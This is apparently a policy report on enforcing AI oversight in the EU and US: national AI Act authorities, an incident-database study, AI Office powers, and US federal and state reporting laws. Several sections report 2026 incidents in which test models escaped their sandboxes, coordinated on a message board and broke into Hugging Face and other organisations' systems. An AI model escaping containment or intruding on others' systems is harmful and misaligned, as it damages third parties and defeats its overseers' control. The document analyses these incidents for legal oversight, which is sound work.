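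According to a newer count by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law country by country, nine states had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026. Another twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law or one appointment, and six had appointed neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies. Germany was still waiting for its parliament to pass a law in June, but by July the Bundesnetzagentur, its telecoms and energy regulator, was describing its tasks as contact point in *Single Point of Contact*.

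*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most governments have given oversight to existing bodies. Some have left out their data protection authorities. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 72 bodies with duties under the Act in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as of September 2026. Two-thirds of these countries divide the work among sector regulators, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. These shares probably include some planned arrangements as well as working ones, since some of the countries had not appointed any authority as of June.

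The forty employers would therefore deal with very different institutions. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Ireland named 15 existing bodies. Hungary's authority is a government minister, although the Act requires authorities to act independently and impartially. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires states to provide enough money and staff, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reported that limited capacity and differing national structures were making consistent enforcement difficult.

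The Omnibus postpones the deadline for companies to comply with the high-risk rules. Its reasons include governments' failure to appoint national authorities on time and the late arrival of technical standards.

### The Dutch coordinator for algorithms

The Netherlands began coordinating its oversight of algorithms before the AI Act existed, because of a scandal over childcare benefits. Over more than a decade, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that many repay large sums. A self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials checked, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the authority fined the tax administration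 €2.75 million at the end of that year.

In January 2023 the data protection authority also became the national coordinator for algorithm oversight. It collects warnings from other regulators, publishes regular reports on the risks of algorithms and AI, and works with those regulators on common interpretations of the rules. It can notice when a benefits office and a bank have the same problem, which their separate regulators would not see. However, it still needs its data protection powers or another regulator to force an organisation to change.

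A Dutch draft law of April 2026 would base enforcement of the AI Act on this arrangement. According to the Future of Life Institute, ten sector authorities would supervise AI in their own fields. The data protection authority and the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure would coordinate them, with the inspectorate as the single point of contact. Supervision under the draft law is more divided than in Cabas Arráiz's account, which classifies the Dutch model as centralised in the data protection authority.

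The AI Act would probably treat a system like the tax administration's as high-risk, because the Act's list includes tools that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The tax administration would have had to assess the system's effects on different groups and send the results to an authority. The assessment might have exposed the use of nationality as an indicator, but the organisation that chose the indicator would also have written the assessment. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament brought the scandal to light, so the right to complain may be at least as valuable as the assessment.

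### What applies in December 2026

In one sense, Articles 72 and 73 already apply. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not change it. The Omnibus changed the start date only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 26 and 27, while Articles 72 to 79 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, accordingly lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since August.

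But these duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. The hiring tool therefore does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027. The requirements that Article 72 monitoring is meant to check have also been postponed.

Article 111 supports the same reading, because it exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates from everything in the Act except its bans, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Together, these provisions mean that Articles 72 and 73 are formally in force but have no systems to apply to until 2 December 2027. The Omnibus does not state this explicitly, and an authority might read it differently, but that authority would have to explain how a provider can owe duties for a category that does not yet apply.

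| Rule | Start date | Effect on the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025, with bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material added on 2 December 2026 | Applies now, for example to emotion recognition in workplaces |
| Articles 72 to 79 | 2 August 2026 | In force, but with no high-risk duties to enforce yet |
| Classification as high-risk, and Articles 26 and 27, for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | The full rules apply to new or significantly redesigned tools |
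| The same rules for safety parts of products | 2 August 2028 | None |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Applies to older tools made for public employers |

Authorities could already investigate the hiring tool if they suspected a banned practice. To act on a biased score, they would have to rely on equality and data protection law, which apply regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

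The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The Omnibus explains that once a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a system, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore buy the hiring tool in 2029 and still be outside the rules. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the language model inside the tool counts as a significant design change. It should count, because hiring models of different generations have favoured different groups, but a provider has an interest in arguing that the replacement is a routine update.

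The main regime no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including monitoring and incident reporting, to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

### A study of 480 incidents

Authorities have no record of enforcing these duties, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and removed scams, deliberate misuse and other cases with little bearing on oversight. This left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the reports and accompanying data for signs that someone had met the requirements of the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk.

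For 77.1% of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Organisations discovered only 24 incidents, or 5%, through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that journalists, users, courts or other outsiders discovered. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly contributes to it.

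The comparison is partly circular. The software used monitoring-related keywords and the way an incident was detected to decide whether it complied with Article 72, so an incident that a company found through its own monitoring was more likely to be coded as compliant. The percentages correspond to 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents and 24 of the 456 others, and a significance test cannot correct for the part of that gap created by the coding rule. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the internal group is small, that the companies in it may be better run in general, and that companies probably fix many problems before the public hears of them. They do not discuss the use of the detection method both to group incidents and to assess compliance.

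The 77.1% figure is also weak because it depends on what public reports mention, and reporters covering a biased hiring tool have little reason to describe the maker's monitoring plan. The study handles missing evidence inconsistently. For the GDPR, it places 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents in a category for insufficient evidence, but for Article 72 it counts most missing evidence as non-compliance.

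These companies also could not have broken Article 72 at the time, because the study appeared in May 2026, before the article's formal start date. Some of the incidents happened years before the EU adopted the Act. "Non-compliant" here can only mean that the public record shows no sign of a practice that the law would later require. The finding that outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents is more useful, and it fits the Dutch case, but a database built from public reports will always contain few problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

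In a fairer test, assessors would rate each company's monitoring from its documents, without knowing how any incident came to light, and then compare how quickly faults were corrected in well-monitored and poorly monitored systems. Authorities could run such a test from December 2027, when they will be able to demand monitoring plans from companies whether or not they have ever reported an incident.

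## The EU AI Office and the agent break-ins of 2026

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, but its rules for general-purpose AI models already do. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces them and received its main powers on 2 August 2026. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had announced that models it was testing had broken into another company's servers. The office's first big case therefore depends on whether a law about products on the market also covers a model that is still in testing.

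### July: two companies disclose break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a sealed test environment without human direction and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, the two were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and they were trying to get the answers to a security test. Days later, after reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

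The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models): biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks by AI and mass manipulation. The Hugging Face incident involved two of them, as The Next Web pointed out in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the incident "from a corporate blog". On 31 July Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The response was fairly quick, but Benifei's complaint was about how the EU found out. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, did not address this either in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), saying only that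 the company had worked closely with the Commission on implementing the Act. A better defence would be that no rule clearly required OpenAI to tell the EU, a point lawyers were soon arguing about.

### 2 August: the AI Office gets its powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. All must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. For the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Office could enforce these duties from 2 August.

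An investigation would normally start with a request for documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. In the OpenAI case, officials could ask for the risk assessment behind the test and a record of what went wrong. They may choose to hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the company first.

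If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member states. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific advisers. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get as much access as the developer's employees have. That may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the servers it runs on, and the ability to alter the model's state while it is running. The Commission can also make the developer switch off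 logging of what the evaluators do, so the company cannot learn which tests they ran and prepare a model for them. Before choosing an expert, the Commission must consider whether that person has had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months.

Access to the model may be of limited use in investigating the break-ins. An evaluation can show that a model is capable of breaking into a server, but not necessarily why the test environment failed to contain it or why nobody stopped it in time. The documents are probably better evidence on those questions.

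Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which set duties for all developers of general-purpose models, but not with Article 55, which sets extra duties for developers of the most advanced models. To request specific safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must therefore first carry out an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern. A developer can shorten the process by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a formal finding against them.

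Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply if developers intentionally or negligently break the rules, give false or incomplete information, refuse access to a model or fail to carry out a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text contains no such distinction. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

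The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation settles whether a fine can cover conduct from before 2 August 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Both companies made their first disclosures before that date.

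In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. This is the closest thing the office has to an emergency brake, but it would have done little in July. The Commission needs initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, which is hard to find if the Act does not cover testing. Keeping a model off the market also does not stop its developer from running it in a laboratory.

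### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 sets the reporting duty for the most advanced models, and Article 73 sets a separate one for high-risk systems. Under Article 55, developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

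The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out these duties in more detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on its safety and security chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code, while Meta refused. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more information requests to companies that don't sign.

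Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For other incidents, the deadlines match those of Article 73, and the period again starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for disruptions of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that companies must then update their reports and keep them for at least five years.

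The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by publishing a form, described in MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, and by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal is not sure that this promise will hold in practice.

A model breaking into Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If the reporting duty applied to a model in testing, OpenAI would have had five days to report the breach after learning of it.

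### 24 August: the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal demands for information three weeks after its powers began. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, they were sent on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought was misleading. Developers of the most advanced models got additional questions about Article 55.

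The Commission told MLex (2026) that more than 30 companies around the world had received requests by early September. So many requests were clearly more than a reaction to two incidents. In May, Christoph had suggested writing to every signatory of the code at the start, to make such requests routine and to show, before anything went wrong, which companies had fallen behind.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later described three topics in the requests: security, external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Monitoring matters beyond this case because the EU could learn from developers' answers what companies already know about the use of their models. Stein and colleagues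 had wanted governments to start asking about this in 2024.

It is less clear when the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins themselves. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report, they had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found these insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Most likely, the office followed its general questions in August with specific ones in the autumn.

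### September: does the Act cover a test?

The case against the AI Office rests on Article 2(8) of the AI Act. As reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the article exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, an explanatory passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that the exemption includes research aimed at making a product.

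In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concluded in August that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Küsters argues that Article 55's reporting duty covers only models on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters considers this a serious gap because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Air accident investigators, by comparison, investigate accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. Küsters wants the Commission to explain how companies should report such incidents, whether in the code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a new mechanism.

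Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out and starts operating in the real world. Four arguments of varying strength could support that conclusion.

The simplest argument against the Article 2(8) exemption depends on whether OpenAI was already selling one of the models in the EU when the break-in happened. The exemption covers only what happens before release, so it would be a poor fit for a model already on sale. Faegre Drinker's account implies that one of OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was public by the time of the disclosure, but Küsters and MLex both describe the models involved as unreleased. The AI Office would therefore have to establish which model did what, and when.

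Another argument relies on an exception in Article 2(8), which keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act's scope. But the phrase more naturally describes a trial that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory, such as letting a few hospitals try a new system, than a laboratory test that goes wrong, even one that reaches real servers like Hugging Face's. MLex found it unclear how the exception applies to an escape.

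The Commission has suggested a broader argument, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had set out the legal basis before the break-ins. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A developer whose engineers in Dublin used an unreleased model to write code could therefore already have duties under the Act for that model.

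This reasoning is stronger for internal use than for testing. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting work done before any deployment, internal or external, so a model that a company had only tested would remain outside the Act. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act separately exempts models built solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and would not normally cover a company that uses AI to improve its next product, but admits that the line between scientific and commercial research is unclear. Even Pistillo regards the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

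The most promising argument is that the developer took inadequate precautions before the escape. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from the "development" of their most advanced models, as well as from their sale or use. The code of practice accordingly expects precautions throughout a model's life, including before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The inadequate precautions would then be the breach, whether or not an exemption covered the escape itself. The argument is strongest for models that later go on sale, because their developer clearly becomes subject to Article 55, and weaker for models that never leave the laboratory.

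If the last argument succeeds and the others fail, the Commission could fine OpenAI for testing a model carelessly but not for failing to disclose the result. That would not resolve Benifei's complaint, because the next developer could still decide for itself whether to tell anyone.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators should change the law if the exemption is that broad, because the danger begins as soon as the technology exists, even before a company releases it. Meanwhile, another incident involving OpenAI's models had become public, this time targeting a German website.

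The dispute matters for the oversight of AI in use because authorities normally decide whether a system is in use by looking for real users or real decisions. The models in these tests had neither, yet they broke into outside organisations' systems. An authority that begins monitoring only on the release date will miss that kind of harm. It may also miss a long period of ordinary use, since companies often use their best models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

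A very broad reading also has drawbacks. If every failed test brought the risk of a large fine, developers might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities or disclose less about them. Küsters observes that everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from what two companies chose to disclose. If developers had to report escapes from testing but were not automatically penalized for them, the public would depend less on voluntary disclosure, and developers would not be discouraged from testing.

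### 9 October: the experts and the staff

On 9 October the AI Office's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed how well people can still monitor models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent members, most of them academics, in June for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

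Besides giving advice, the panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office an alert about a model, which allows the office to demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. A third of the members can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain information from a developer. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the special meeting but no alert.

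The experts advise part-time, so most of the work falls on a small staff. The Next Web reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people and the whole office more than 140. The figures of 36 and over 40 probably describe the same unit at different dates. On either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

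Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can hire independent experts, but their help will be limited because few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models and some of them will have worked for the developers.

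Before August, the office had also struggled to get access to the models. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Requests for access are now binding, and a refusal can lead to a fine even if the developer has done nothing else wrong. This new power probably matters more here than extra staff would, because evaluators cannot test a model without access to it.

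The AI Office still has to find out that something has happened. It has opened three channels for tips, all confidential:

- The Complaint Tool lets anyone report a provider of AI systems that the office supervises.
- The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models.
- A third channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* says they can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including failures to report serious incidents.

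The Whistleblower Tool is likely to be the most useful channel for incidents in testing, because few people outside a company know what happens in its tests. The victim of a break-in may not fit any of the channels well. If an escaped model attacked a German website, the website's operator would not be a customer of the developer, and the complaint would concern a model in testing, whereas the general tool covers providers of finished AI systems. The operator could still write to the office if it could tell that the intruder was an AI model and whose it was.

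### December: formal investigations in prospect

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not opened proceedings, and had not said publicly how it would deal with the exemption for testing.

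The threat of a fine is the office's main means of pressure. Article 93 and the rules on interim measures also allow it to keep a model off the European market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that it cannot do so, but he is right that a fine is the main penalty if a developer refuses to comply, and that people may still find a banned model on the internet. Fines also risk political retaliation. After Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Both companies in this case are also American.

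Even if proceedings open soon, a decision could take a long time. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, then others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, though Christoph believes they made platforms take the law more seriously.

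## US federal and state oversight of advanced AI

The United States has no single law like the EU AI Act. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, broke into other companies' systems in 2026, no federal AI law required the two companies to tell the government. Oversight consists of a federal testing centre that depends on companies' consent, a series of White House orders and agreements, rules for federal agencies' own AI, and state laws that require reports of the most serious incidents. Members of Congress made three broader proposals in the second half of 2026, but none had become law by early December.

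### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the federal government. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reshaped and renamed it in June 2025. Congress has not established the center in law. A draft bill of June 2026 would have done so, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Until Congress passes a similar bill, a later secretary could change the center's task or close it.

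CAISI signed its first voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

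The agreements therefore partly provide the extension that Stein and colleagues proposed, although retesting a released model is different from receiving data on how people use it. Like most AI institutes, CAISI cannot fine a company or order it to repair or withdraw anything.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would slightly expand oversight by letting federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on how much AI research their models do, including work that no person reviews.

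### Testing before release

The White House's testing policy began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), Mythos triggered the government's initial fears. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026.

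The order required several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

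A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also left out the Commerce Secretary, whom the signed order includes only in a consulting role, acting through NIST. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, so NIST has a minor part in the policy despite having the most experience of testing these models for the government. The order also rules out using its framework as the basis for a mandatory licence.

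This framework does not apply once a model is in general use. The research institute Data & Society criticised the idea for this reason when it was first reported. *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* objected to "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment" and asked for oversight from development through use, with audits and impact assessments. It also quoted the government's own evidence, a NIST study by Rao and colleagues that calls monitoring after release crucial.

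The objection is strong for most of these harms. For example, a test of hacking ability will not reveal that a hiring tool marks down older applicants. The objection is weaker for the danger the order was written to address. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, a month's head start for the people who repair that software may be more useful than any report filed after an attack.

### Withdrawing a model already in use

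On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a little-known export control power to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter, which the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand summarised in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

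Officials cited an undisclosed national security concern, which they later described as a narrow "jailbreak", or way around a model's safeguards. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

The federal government can therefore take a model out of use very quickly, even without an AI law. But export controls are meant to regulate what foreigners receive, and Americans lost access here only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The senators accepted that the concern may have been real, but complained that nobody outside the talks knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet or what it had to do to satisfy the department. They also warned that customers might move to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn overnight.

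SiliconANGLE reports that the White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Submitting a model for testing is voluntary under the June order, but companies have a good reason to do so after seeing Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon.

### The companies' promises

After the break-ins became public, the administration turned to the companies' chief executives. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement provides for internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress, but no means of enforcement.

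The commitment originally had no dates, but the White House published some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its first board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

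Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary commitments like these go, and that audits should be compulsory and independent. The new deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not resolve these objections, because the company still chooses the auditor and the progress reports go to a committee of its own board.

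### Federal agencies' own AI

The government has firmer rules for the AI it uses itself. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. While the system is in use, the agency must:

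- monitor its performance and watch for harmful effects
- train the staff who operate it and keep people in a position to intervene
- give those it affects a way to appeal, with a person reviewing the decision where appropriate
- ask users and the public for feedback.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, and they must stop using high-impact systems that do not meet its requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Most agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. National security systems are exempt.

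These duties are close to those the EU AI Act will place on public bodies, and they started earlier. Their weak point is that each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact and then checks its own work. Software that decides disability claims would clearly qualify, but a chatbot that only answers questions about those claims might not, because nobody formally bases a decision on its answers. Those answers could still discourage eligible people from applying.

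The memorandum does not apply to state governments. California's main law on advanced AI does not fill this gap because it does not cover systems that governments use to score people and deny them services, according to the news outlet CalMatters (2025).

### Reporting laws in California and New York

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern advanced AI. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues in part for adverse event reporting, in which an authority collects accounts of harm after a model's release. The report argues that even perfectly designed precautions will miss something, and that the harms that occur in practice matter more as more people adopt a model. Adverse event reporting may not require a new AI regulator. Reports of harm could alert an existing authority to a problem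 it already has the power to fix, or show that no authority has that power.

They also discuss which companies a law should cover. The law can set a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model or on the model's effect on the world, such as its number of users. They consider any threshold imperfect and advise legislators to include a way to change it.

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, three months after the report appeared. It requires reports, but of much rarer events than the academics' argument would suggest. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

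- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

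New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline and higher fines.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The largest developers, with revenue above $500 million |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
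| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Sources differ over which AI developers must report in California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a duty on large developers, whereas the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee read the bill as covering any developer of a frontier model. The difference has little practical effect because, as the law firm O'Melveny explains, only large developers face the fines, which the state's attorney general enforces.

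Another SB 53 requirement may prove more useful. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models every three months, or on another schedule it sets out in writing, according to the office's page on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries cover models that may not yet be available to the public, a stage at which the EU's powers are in doubt.

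The text of California's AI law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, risk summaries and employees' disclosures from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether any company has filed an incident report. Officials may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, though CalMatters notes that they may redact parts first. The law provides for an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027. New York has nothing to publish yet because its law has not taken effect.

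### The break-in that California did not count

At least one well-known incident did not require a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that around 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a shared message board during a cybersecurity test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of the law.

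OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was apparently far below the definition's $1 billion threshold. Only the category for deception might have applied, and only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that suggested a risk of catastrophe. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped if the state's amended definition has the same limits.

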